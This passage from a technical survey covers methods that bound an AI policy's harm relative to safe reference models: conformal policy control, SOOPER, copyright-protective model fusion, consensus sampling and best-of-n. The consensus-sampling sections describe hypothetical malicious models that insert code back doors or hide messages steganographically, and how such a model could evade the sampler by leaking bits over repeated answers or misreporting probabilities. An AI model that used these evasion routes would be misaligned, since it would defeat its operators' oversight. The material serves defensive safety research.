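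Operators who want a true ratio bound $B$ can correct for this by raising $\beta$ until $\beta/\psi(\beta)$ reaches $B$. Multiplying $\beta$ by a factor greater than 1 multiplies $\psi(\beta)$ by at most that factor, so $\beta/\psi(\beta)$ never falls as $\beta$ rises. It starts at 1 and ends at the optimised policy's own largest ratio.

The constrained policy differs from a quantilizer. With a true bound of 4, it makes one change with probability 0.2, a few with probability 0.6 and many with probability 0.2. If designs with more changes score higher, a quantilizer with the same bound would make a few changes with probability 0.8 and many with probability 0.2, but never just one. The quantilizer has the higher expected score, but it needs a ranking of the actions, while the constrained policy needs only their probabilities under $\gamma$ and $p$.

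### Conformal risk control

To choose $\beta$, Prinster and colleagues adapt conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024 for choosing a setting from a finite number of records. Suppose a program lists possible diagnoses for each patient, and the loss is 1 if the right one is missing. Let $\lambda$ be the length of the list, $L_i(\lambda)$ the loss for past patient $i$, $M$ the largest possible loss and $\alpha$ the average loss the operators will tolerate. With $n$ past patients, the method takes the smallest $\lambda$ for which

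$$\frac{M+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The extra $M$ stands for the next patient's loss, which is still unknown. With 100 records and a tolerance of 10 per cent, the list must be long enough to miss at most 9 past diagnoses instead of 10.

The expected loss for the next patient is then at most $\alpha$. The proof assumes that the patients are exchangeable: every order of arrival is equally likely, so the next patient is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$. If the program could use all $n+1$ losses to choose the shortest list that kept their average within $\alpha$, the next patient's expected loss would be at most $\alpha$. The program instead counts the unknown loss as $M$, which can only make the list longer, and a longer list never misses a diagnosis that a shorter one includes.

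That last step requires the loss to be monotone, so that a safer setting never increases it. Changing $\beta$ changes how often the policy proposes each protein, not how hard that protein is to produce, and the failure rate can move in either direction. Suppose designs with a few changes failed 80 per cent of the time and all the others 5 per cent. The failure rate would be 24 per cent under $\gamma$, 52 per cent at $\beta=1$ and 28 per cent under $p$.

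### Why losses that rise and fall needed new theory

The remedy is to start at the safe end and stop at the first setting that fails the test, so that every setting up to the chosen one has passed. This prevents the search from missing a dangerous region in the middle, but it does not fully restore the guarantee, as Prinster and colleagues prove with a small counterexample. The table gives the losses for a tolerance of 0.2 and a largest loss of 0.3.

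| Setting | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (boldest) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 (safest) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three cases are past records and the other comes next. A setting passes if the two recorded losses add up to at most 0.30. If A comes next, every setting passes and the search reaches setting 1, where the loss on A is 0.30. The search stops at setting 2 if B comes next and at setting 3 if C comes next, and the loss on that case is again 0.30. The loss therefore always exceeds the tolerance of 0.2.

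The counterexample works because the chosen setting changes abruptly depending on which cases are in the records. The guarantee for conformal policy control therefore includes a term for this instability:

$$\text{expected loss}\;\le\;\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,M-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds the average proportional change in the chosen $\beta$ when one record replaces another. If $\alpha$ is 0.25, $M$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.04, the limit is 0.28.

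A small change in $\beta$ must also have only a small effect on behaviour, which the formula for $p_\beta$ ensures. Raising $\beta$ by 10 per cent changes no action's probability by more than a factor of 1.1, whatever the two policies are. The operators therefore need no assumption about how smoothly the world responds. For a definite limit, they do need a value for $\varepsilon$, which the theorem does not give. For the related problem where the setting changes the loss directly, Prinster and colleagues show how to reach $\alpha$ exactly by running the search at a stricter tolerance, and state that an analogous correction exists for policies.

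### From records to a threshold

The full procedure has these steps:

1. Run the safe policy, record the losses and rewards, and set some records aside for calibration.
2. Train the optimised policy on the other records.
3. Draw some proposals from the optimised policy without carrying them out, and calculate the density ratio for these and for the calibration records. The ratios supply a grid of thresholds to try.
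4. Starting with the smallest threshold, estimate the constrained policy's risk, and stop when the estimate exceeds $\alpha$. Use the last threshold that passed.

The estimate in the fourth step combines importance weighting with the allowance for an unknown next case:

$$\hat R(\beta)=\frac{M\,w_{\max}+\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{w_{\max}+\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{p_\beta(a_i)}{\gamma(a_i)}.$$

Here $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight among the proposals. The constrained policy might strongly favour the next action, so the formula assigns that action this weight and the maximum possible harm.

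For the laboratory, some of the thresholds give these results.

| β | One change | A few | Many | Largest ratio attained | Estimated failure rate | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (copy γ) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 | 12.5% | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2 | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 2.5 | 23.8% | 24.7% |
| 1.2 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 24.6% | 25.5% |
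| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4 | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 12 (use p) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 12 | 54.5% | 57.1% |

If the laboratory tolerates a failure rate of 25 per cent, the search stops at 1.2, which would have passed without the correction, and the laboratory uses a threshold of 1.

The correction has a larger effect when records are scarce. The weights average 1 under $\gamma$, so $n$ of them add up to about $n$. If $M$ is 1 and none of the records shows a failure, a threshold passes only if the largest ratio is at most about

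$$\frac{n\,\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

With 20 clean records and a tolerance of 25 per cent, the largest allowed ratio is about 6.7. With 1,000 clean records and a tolerance of 1 per cent, it is about 10. If the operators accept only one disaster in a million actions, the largest allowed ratio is about 1 even with a million clean records, which means copying the safe policy. The method is therefore useful for frequent, tolerable failures but can do little about catastrophes that must almost never happen.

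### Rejection sampling at deployment

A language model can produce so many possible outputs that nobody can add them up to find $\psi(\beta)$ exactly. Rejection sampling draws from the constrained policy without it. The system draws an action from the safe policy and accepts it with probability

$$\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{p(a)}{\beta\gamma(a)}\Big\}.$$

If it rejects the action, it draws again. At $\beta=1$, the laboratory's system accepts every design with a few or many changes and one in seven of those with a single change. It accepts 40 per cent of all draws, so it needs 2.5 draws on average. The average number of draws always equals $\beta/\psi(\beta)$, so in this version a looser true ratio bound requires proportionately more computation.

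The system can also draw from the optimised policy and accept each draw with probability $\min\{1,\beta\gamma(a)/p(a)\}$, which takes $1/\psi(\beta)$ draws on average. When $\beta$ is above 1, this takes fewer draws than sampling from the safe policy. At $\beta=2$, the laboratory's system needs an average of four draws from the safe policy but two from the optimised one. The control is applied only when the system acts, so the operators can change their tolerance without retraining either policy, though they must find a new threshold.

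### What the guarantee requires

The safe policy's true average loss must be at most $\alpha$, and no loss may exceed $M$. The two policies must also be able to take the same actions. If the safe policy never makes a certain kind of design, its records contain no evidence about such designs. Mixing a little of one policy into the other formally meets this condition, but very rare designs will still be missing from the records.

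The environment must also stay the same. The method corrects for the change in the system's own behaviour, but not for changes in the questions it receives or in the harm an action does. If the laboratory switches to a different type of cell, past failures may no longer predict new ones, so the laboratory has to recalibrate.

The guarantee holds on average over contexts and over the random choice of calibration records. A chatbot that meets a 5 per cent limit overall might give false answers to 1 per cent of questions about colds and 30 per cent of questions about a rare disease.

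In later rounds, the records come from several earlier policies, each trained on data from those before it. Computing the exact weights then requires summing over every order in which the records could have arrived, which is infeasible. Prinster and colleagues instead treat the records as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies and estimate the largest weight from samples. The theorem covers only the exact weights, so part of the evidence for the practical version has to come from the experiments.

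### Three experiments

The medical experiment tests the new search without a density ratio. It uses about 4,850 health questions from four collections. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each claim against a reference answer. The system deletes claims whose confidence score falls below a threshold, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. This loss is not monotone in the threshold. If an answer has a true claim scored 0.6 and a false one scored 0.9, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 deletes the true claim and increases the false share from 50% to 100%.

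Prinster and colleagues compared their search with two baselines. One replaces each loss with the highest loss at any stricter threshold, which makes the loss monotone, and then applies ordinary conformal risk control. The other, Learn Then Test, uses statistical tests to find settings that are safe with high probability. Over 25 random splits of the data and 20 tolerances from 0.5 to 10 per cent, their search kept the average share of false claims within the tolerance and retained at least as many true claims as the baselines, often many more.

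Conformal policy control's advantage over Learn Then Test comes partly from giving a weaker guarantee, which limits the average loss rather than the chance of a bad result. The share of false claims jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's score, so the theorem's smoothness condition gives no useful limit here, and the support for this use is mainly experimental. A language model judged the claims, so the result applies to that model's verdicts, which may differ from the medical facts.

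The second experiment does use the ratio bound. In active learning, a program chooses which examples to have labelled to improve its predictions quickly. The datasets covered robot-arm movements (8,192 records), noise from aircraft wing sections (1,503) and medical spending (33,005). The program began with 48 records, about ten of them for calibration, and added ten more one at a time, giving priority to those where its predictions were most uncertain. Prinster and colleagues marked records with unusual combinations of features as likely to be infeasible and set a tolerance of 20 per cent.

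The controlled program kept infeasible choices at the target rate on all three datasets while its prediction error fell. In some cases, its error was lower than that of the same program without control. Infeasible records had noisier labels, so a program that avoided them got better data.

The biomolecular experiment used Ehrlich functions, artificial puzzles that imitate the design of molecules such as antibodies. A sequence of 32 symbols, from an alphabet of 32, scores well if it contains four hidden patterns. It is infeasible if it contains a forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols. Prinster and colleagues produced about 100,000 scored sequences with a genetic algorithm, which improves sequences by mutation and selection. The safe policy was a small language model, with 14 million parameters, trained on the improvements.

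They then optimised the model over 20 rounds with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better output in each pair. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals were soon infeasible. With control, the infeasible share followed the chosen tolerance and the scores still improved. Tolerances above 0.6 produced slightly better results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials on sequences that could not score.

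This finding is plausible wherever a failed trial uses up part of a limited budget and gives the system little information. But a tolerance of 0.6 still allows most proposals to fail, which may be acceptable in a laboratory but would not be in a hospital. Prinster and colleagues also chose this training method because earlier work found it produced many infeasible sequences, so policy control had more of them to remove than it might elsewhere.

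A further test ran a standard optimiser, which learns the constraint as it goes, with and without conformal control on an artificial two-dimensional problem. Without it, violations exceeded the 40 per cent limit at all three settings of the optimiser's randomness. Adding conformal control kept them well below the limit, with similar or slightly better rewards.

### Measured harm and unmeasured harm

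Conformal policy control limits one measured loss to a level operators set in advance, subject to the stability term. Taylor's conservative cost constraint also covers unmeasured costs, but it limits costs only relative to the base distribution.

Measuring a harm allows a looser bound on the density ratio for that harm. The laboratory's safe policy fails 12.5 per cent of the time, so with the density-ratio constraint alone, the laboratory would need a bound of 2 to keep failures below 25 per cent. In its records, failures are less concentrated than in the worst case, so it can use a bound of 2.5.

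But the calibrated threshold gives no assurance about other harms. Suppose one in 1,000 designs from the safe policy is toxic, all the toxic designs have many changes, and nobody tests for toxicity. If every design were easy to produce, the search would run to the end of the grid and select the optimised policy unchanged. Toxic designs would then be 12 times as common as under the safe policy. The increase could be far greater with a language model, whose largest density ratio may be extremely high.

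The operators can have both protections by removing from the grid every threshold whose true ratio $\beta/\psi(\beta)$ exceeds a bound they have chosen for unmeasured harms. The search then limits the measured loss as before, and no other harm can grow by more than the chosen multiple. They must measure that multiple relative to the original safe policy in every round. Prinster and colleagues allow each round to use the previous round's constrained policy as its reference. Fresh records still keep the measured loss under control if the operators do this, but an unmeasured harm can grow by the full multiple again each round.

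### Falling back instead of staying close

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a conservative policy but doesn't limit the density ratio. Its system, SOOPER, follows a new policy as long as the conservative one could still take over safely. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the conservative policy. If the total reaches the budget, the conservative policy acts instead. For example, a robot that has used 4 of its budget of 10 may take an action with a forecast of 5, but not one with a forecast of 7.

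The forecast comes from a model of how the environment behaves, and includes a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the robot can explore further. SOOPER trains the new policy in simulation and ends each simulated run when the conservative policy would take over. The final reward is a cautious estimate of what the conservative policy would earn from then on, so the new policy learns to avoid a takeover when it can do better by itself.

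Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every learning episode. The proof requires a well-calibrated model, random disturbances of a known form, limits on how sharply the environment responds to actions, and a conservative policy that is safe under every model the system initially considers possible.

SOOPER can permit an action that the conservative policy almost never takes if its model predicts that the robot can recover. Conformal policy control needs no model of the environment, but it would allow such an action only rarely, even if recovery were easy. SOOPER's extra freedom is safe only if the forecast includes every cost that matters. If the cost function ignores scratches to the floor, the robot could scratch it at every step without triggering the conservative policy, whereas a ratio bound would limit the scratches to a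 multiple of what the conservative policy causes.

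## Using several reference models at once

A ratio bound is only as good as its base distribution, and operators often have no single distribution they know to be safe. A language model trained on the open web may have memorised copyrighted books, and one from an outside supplier may contain a fault that no test reveals. If operators have several models that are unlikely to share a fault, they can limit an output's probability relative to more than one of them.

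### A model trained without the protected work

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, applied this idea to copyright. To prove infringement in the United States, an author must show that the copier had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. A coincidental resemblance does not count. For each protected work $C$, Vyas and colleagues therefore compare the model $p$ with a safe model trained without access to $C$. The model is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$, protected work $C$ and output $y$,

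$$p(y\mid x)\;\le\;2^k\,\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x).$$

This is the ratio bound with $B = 2^k$, except that each work has its own base distribution. By the event form of the bound, $p$ is at most $2^k$ times as likely to produce a copy of $C$ as a model trained without $C$ is. If $C$ is a poem that the model trained without it would produce by chance once in $10^{30}$ attempts, and $k$ is 10, then $p$ produces it at most about once in $10^{27}$ attempts.

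If a user pastes the poem into the prompt and asks for it back, the safe model would repeat it too, so the bound permits the copy. Vyas and colleagues think this is reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor for what its user pastes into it.

### Combining two half-trained models

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any given work, at least one of the models, $q_1$ or $q_2$, is safe. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1:

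$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of the two models' probabilities, which measures how much the models overlap. The numerator never exceeds either model's probability, so the density ratio to each model is at most $1/Z(x)$.

Suppose that half the time each model outputs a text it has memorised, and otherwise it draws from a distribution that both have learned. Neither model gives any probability to the other's memorised text, so the minimum of the two probabilities is zero for both texts, and the combined model draws only from the shared distribution. $Z$ is ½ and the largest density ratio is 2, so $k$ is 1.

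The combined model differs from each half-model by no more than the half-models differ from each other, measured by total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event). If the half-models are within 1 per cent of each other, the combined model is within 1 per cent of both, even if the difference between them consists entirely of copying. But each half-model learns from only half the data, and taking the minimum suppresses anything that only one half contains, whether it is a useful fact or a copied paragraph.

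A second algorithm draws an output from a model trained on all the data. If the output's probability under that model is more than $2^k$ times its probability under either half-model, the algorithm rejects it and draws again. If it accepts a share $\nu$ of the draws, the ratio bound is $2^k/\nu$.

Vyas and colleagues tested this algorithm on a generator of small images. They treated two images as protected and added many copies of them to the training data, so that these made up about 2 per cent of it. With $k = 500$, the algorithm rejected 3.5 per cent of draws, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. They estimate that a safe model produces any particular image of this kind with a probability of about $2^{-7680}$, so even a ratio of $2^{500}$ meaningfully limits exact copies, though not necessarily the much larger set of similar images.

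### Text written one token at a time

Taking the minimum over every possible text is infeasible, so Vyas and colleagues combined the models one token at a time in their language experiment. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either half-model (a loss of 3.16 against 3.2, for models with 350 million parameters). The bound on the log ratio averaged only 7 per cent of a token's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the token is.

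An average can hide a very large density ratio on particular passages. Suppose the combined model happens to write the opening words of a novel that only $q_1$ has memorised. $q_1$ gives each next word of the novel a probability of 1, and $q_2$ gives it 0.1. The minimum is 0.1 for that word and zero for all others, so after rescaling, the combined model also gives it a probability of 1. The density ratio to $q_2$ is therefore 10 for each word and $10^{100}$ over 100 words.

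Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, deal with this by tracking the probability each model assigns to the whole text so far. If one model has assigned it a higher probability, their method picks the next token to even out the two models' expected log-probabilities, or follows the other model entirely. They tested it on pairs of models deliberately overtrained on 3,000 samples each, and it reduced copying by a factor of more than 25. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) instead sets one budget for the whole output, relative to a single model trained only on permissively licensed text.

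A prompt can cause the same failure that an opening line can. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, considers a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. Given that description, the half-model trained on the work outputs it with certainty. The minimum is then zero for every other output, so the combined model reproduces the work every time. A request for rhyming advice about getting through life could return the whole of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The guarantee still holds, but $k$ depends on the prompt and is very large for this one.

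Fixing $k$ in advance doesn't solve the problem if a user can ask many questions, because each answer may leak up to $k$ bits. For any $k$ above zero, Cohen constructs models that are $k$-near access-free relative to coin tosses but still let a user recover all the training data. These constructions are artificial, and Cohen accepts that the bound may be useful in many natural settings. Popular works pose a more ordinary difficulty because they are quoted all over the web. If a poem appears in both halves of the data, both models may have memorised it, and taking the lower of their two probabilities then doesn't remove it. When a work appears in at most $r$ items, splitting the data into $r+1$ parts guarantees that at least one model is trained without it, but each model then has less data to learn from.

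### Consensus sampling

In the copyright problem, every model may be faulty, but the developers know how the data was divided. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) study a harder case in which some models may be malicious and nobody knows which. They are particularly concerned with steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text or images. Some forms provably cannot be detected from the output alone. However, a model that hides a message gives its output a much higher probability than other models do.

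The operators have $m$ models and assume that at least $s$ of them are safe. They also choose a number of rounds, $R$. In each round, the sampler does the following:

1. It picks one of the models at random and draws an output $y$ from it.
2. It computes the probability that every model gives to $y$, and ranks these from the smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to the largest, $p_{(m)}(y)$.
3. It returns $y$ with probability

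$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i(y)},$$

which is the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities divided by the average of them all.

If the algorithm has returned nothing after $R$ rounds, it abstains. With $s = m$ it accepts every draw, so it is no safer than picking a model at random. With $s = 1$ it uses the minimum, as the copyright algorithm does.

### The bound on risk

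Let $U$ be any set of unsafe outputs, and call the probability that a model's output falls in $U$ its risk. Let $p_{(i)}(U)$ be the $i$-th smallest of the models' risks. A sampler with output distribution $q$ is $R$-robust if

$$q(U)\;\le\;R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U)\qquad\text{for every set }U.$$

In words, its risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models, whatever turns out to be unsafe.

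To prove this for consensus sampling, start with one round. The chance of drawing $y$ is the average of all $m$ probabilities, which cancels the denominator of the acceptance probability. One round therefore returns $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest. Over $R$ rounds the probability is at most $R$ times that. Now let $J$ be the $s$ models with the lowest risk on $U$. At any output, the $s$ smallest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities from the models in $J$, so

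$$q(U)\;\le\;R\sum_{y\in U}\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)\;\le\;R\sum_{y\in U}\frac1s\sum_{j\in J}p_j(y)\;=\;R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{j\in J}p_j(U).$$

With a single reference model $p$, both $m$ and $s$ are 1 and the definition becomes $q(U)\le R\,p(U)$ for every $U$, which is the event form of the ratio bound with $B = R$. With more models, Kalai and colleagues show that $q$ is $R$-robust exactly when it obeys the ratio bound relative to the average of each group of $s$ models. One of those groups contains only safe models, and the operators do not have to identify it because the bound holds for every group.

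### Three models, one with a back door

In this hypothetical example, three models write the login routine for a website. Models A and B are safe, and C nearly always inserts a hidden back door. The operators set $s = 2$.

| Output | A | B | C | Average of two smallest | Average of all | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine from a standard library | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.060 | 0.280 | 0.420 | 0.67 |
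| Routine written from scratch | 0.299 | 0.499 | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0.279 | 0.61 |
| Routine with a back door | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.301 | 0.003 |

Picking a model at random would produce a back door 30 per cent of the time. Consensus sampling draws one just as often but almost always rejects it.

| Rounds, R | Sampler abstains | Back door | Limit from R-robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.10% | 0.1% |
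| 2 | 30% | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.21% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.22% | 1.0% |

The sampler would be just as likely to reject C's most probable output if it were a brilliant solution that A and B were unlikely to produce. Kalai and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because the only model able to produce such a solution could also be the malicious one. They cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the American standards body approved and that later turned out to have a back door.

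### Overlap and abstention

Let $Z$ now be the chance that one round returns an output. To compute $Z$, we average the $s$ smallest probabilities for each output, then sum these averages over all outputs. The sampler abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. In the example, $Z$ is about 0.45.

A malicious model can lower $Z$ by giving no probability to ordinary outputs, but the damage is limited if most of the models are safe. With three models of which two are safe, the second-smallest probability at any output is at least the lower of the two safe models' probabilities, so $Z$ is at least half the overlap between the safe models. A and B overlap by 0.8, so the chance of abstaining is at most $0.6^R$ whatever probabilities C assigns. If the overlap were only 0.2, the limit would be $0.9^R$, and the operators might need 44 rounds to bring abstentions below 1 per cent.

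More rounds do not raise the risk indefinitely. As $R$ grows, the sampler approaches a distribution that never abstains, whose risk is at most $1/Z$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models. With an overlap of 0.2, the risk is at most 10 times that average, even after 44 rounds.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that this trade-off is the best possible. Any other distribution that never abstains must give some output $y$ more probability than this one does. If $y$ is the only unsafe output and the safe models are the $s$ that give it the least probability, the other distribution's risk is more than $1/Z$ times the safe models' average risk. Abstaining part of the time reduces risk in proportion, so any sampler that abstains no more often than consensus sampling, but has a different output distribution, has a higher worst-case multiple. Operators who knew that C was faulty could do better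 by removing it.

### Two experiments with hidden messages

In the first experiment, Kalai and colleagues used strings of 64 bits. Each bit had a 50 per cent chance of being a one in the first safe source and a 52 per cent chance in the second. In the unsafe source, some of the bits, at secret positions, were fixed to spell out a message. They ran 20,000 trials for each combination of message length and number of rounds (one to five).

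The results matched the rates predicted by the theory. A one-bit message appears by chance in half of the fair coin's strings, so the sampler does little to suppress it, and with five rounds it appears in about 70 per cent of cases. An eight-bit message appears by chance in one in 256 strings. Picking a source at random would produce it about a third of the time, but the sampler produces it about 0.4 per cent of the time with one round and 0.8 per cent with five. With five rounds, the sampler abstains in roughly 6 per cent of trials.

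The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images from text. For each of 30 prompts, two sources sampled ordinary images from the model, and a third hid an invented 20-digit credit card number in its images. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 images that contained one.

| Method | Abstained | Returned a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of source | 0% | 33% |
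| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

Each rate of zero comes from only 30 prompts, so its 95 per cent confidence interval extends to 12 per cent. The test was also easy, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a sanity check. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The third source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made it as conspicuous as possible.

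### Low overlap, shared faults and repeated questions

Separately trained language models may overlap very little, particularly in long texts. Suppose one model uses a certain style of punctuation 60 per cent of the time and another uses it 40 per cent of the time, with both using the same alternative style otherwise. For a single choice their overlap is 0.8. For 100 independent choices it is about 0.04, and the sampler would usually abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model tends to keep to the style it started with, in which case there is only one choice and the overlap stays at 0.8.

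There are several proposed ways to increase overlap among the reference models. Questions with short, fixed answers, such as yes or no, cause little difficulty. For longer answers, different large models could each give a brief hint to the same small, trusted model, which would write the final answer. Developers could also train models to stay close to a common distribution.

Such measures may make shared faults more likely. If every model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt, the sampler gives it too. An attacker gains little by planting a back door in one of three models, but a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) often works on many models. Models from unrelated developers are less likely to fail together, but also less likely to agree on the wording of a safe answer.

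The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so harm can accumulate over repeated calls, as it does for a quantilizer. Kalai and colleagues show that a malicious model can influence each answer by at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits, because its effect is equivalent to choosing one of $R$ safe draws or abstaining. At $R = 4$ that is about 2.3 bits, so the model could leak a 20-digit number (about 67 bits) in as few as 29 answers.

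The sampler also needs correct probabilities from every model. If C's supplier reported a probability of 0.001 for the back door instead of 0.900, the sampler would accept the back door every time C proposed it. Operators therefore have to run the models themselves or check the figures some other way. Many commercial services do not reveal probabilities.

### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that frequent abstention makes consensus sampling impractical, and proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always answers. The algorithm runs the same $R$ rounds but keeps the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it takes up to $s$ of the rejected outputs with the highest chances of acceptance. It then adds up the $m-s$ largest probabilities that the models gave each of these outputs, and returns the one with the largest total.

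The bound on risk gains a second term:

$$q(U)\;\le\;R\,\mu(U)+(1-Z)^R\,\rho(U),$$

where $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe models and $\rho(U)$ is the chance that the final step returns something unsafe. The paper treats the second term as negligible because $(1-Z)^R$ shrinks exponentially with $R$. That is correct when $Z$ is reasonably large. When the safe models barely overlap, nearly every answer comes from the final step, and the bound says little.

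In the login example, a single round leaves Reliable Consensus Sampling only one rejected output to return, so it produces a back door 30 per cent of the time, the same rate as choosing a model at random. The rate falls to 24 per cent with two rounds, 1.5 per cent with five and 0.23 per cent with ten. With ten rounds, the original sampler abstains only 0.3 per cent of the time, so the new final step adds few answers. It adds the most answers when there are few rounds, which is also when it is least safe.

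The paper's experiments measured how often the final answer came from a safe model across 8,000 repetitions. They took the safe models' probabilities from real language models and simulated the unsafe models by altering those probabilities.

| Setting and method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority, original | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Safe majority, Reliable | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
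| Unsafe models collude, original | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude, Reliable | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* presents the rise in the first column as a large gain in safety, but this measure counts an abstention as a failure. With the new method, the share of all prompts answered by an unsafe model roughly doubled in both settings. A smaller share of the new method's answers came from unsafe models, especially under collusion, where more than nine in ten of the original sampler's few answers did. An answer from an unsafe model may also be harmless, and the original guarantee concerns the answer, not its source. The original method looks safer for a system that can pass hard cases to a person.

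The paper adds a feedback rule for systems that must always answer. When people later judge an answer unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and excludes it for similar prompts. In the simulations, about 90 per cent of the models identified this way were unsafe. The rule works only if someone recognises the harm afterwards, so it doesn't help against the undetectable messages that consensus sampling was designed to stop.

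## Best-of-n, KL penalties and other limits used with language models

Developers who tune a language model for high scores usually limit how far it may depart from the model they started with. That starting model is the base distribution $\gamma$, and a complete reply to a prompt is an action. The proxy utility is the output of a reward model, a program trained on people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which replies they would like. The true reward of a reply is what people actually want from it.

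### Best-of-n obeys the ratio bound

Best-of-n draws $n$ replies from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. It can return a reply $y$ only if $y$ is among the draws, so

$$p(y)\;\le\;1-(1-\gamma(y))^n\;\le\;n\,\gamma(y).$$

Best-of-n therefore satisfies the conservative cost constraint with $B=n$, even if the reward model gives its top score to a harmful reply.

The same bound holds for any rule that returns one of $n$ draws, because the proof does not depend on how the system chooses among them. One such rule is soft best-of-n, which picks a draw at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the draw's score and $\lambda$ is a temperature. If the number of draws is random, the bound is the average number of draws.

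Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give the exact density ratio of best-of-n to the base model. Let $u$ be a reply's percentile among the base model's replies, from 0 to 1. If no two replies tie, the ratio is $nu^{n-1}$. It rises smoothly to $n$ at $u=1$, whereas the ratio for a quantilizer with $q=1/n$ jumps from 0 to $n$ at its cut-off.

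| Percentile of the reply | Ratio, best-of-10 | Ratio, quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.02 | 0 |
| 80th | 1.3 | 0 |
| 95th | 6.3 | 10 |
| 99th | 9.1 | 10 |

Best-of-10 returns something outside the top tenth about 35 per cent of the time, because none of its ten draws lands there. Its average percentile is 91, compared with 95 for the quantilizer with $q=1/10$. A quantilizer with $q=2/11$ also averages 91, but its largest ratio is 5.5, compared with 10 for best-of-10. In general, the largest ratio for best-of-n is nearly twice that of a quantilizer with the same average percentile.

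Developers can get closer to a quantilizer by drawing $M$ replies and returning one at random from the best $k$. A reply $y$ appears $M\gamma(y)$ times on average among the draws, and the system returns each copy with probability at most $1/k$, so the density ratio never exceeds $M/k$. Choosing at random from the best 10 of 100 replies has the same bound as best-of-10 and an average percentile of nearly 95, but takes ten times as much computation.

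### The KL penalty and the policy it yields

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself, so that a single draw tends to score well. For each prompt, training aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\gamma),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy has a known form, from which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start their analysis:

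$$p(y)=\frac{\gamma(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\gamma(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy's density ratio is $e^{r(y)/\lambda}/Z$, which grows exponentially with the score. Best-of-n and quantilizers use only the ranking of outputs. In the fundraising example, inventing an emergency scores 100 and has probability 0.01 under $\gamma$. The optimal policy for $\lambda=25$ invents one 34 per cent of the time. If inventing an emergency scored 5 instead, it would still rank first, but the policy would do it only 1.1 per cent of the time. Best-of-10 does it 9.6 per cent of the time in both cases.

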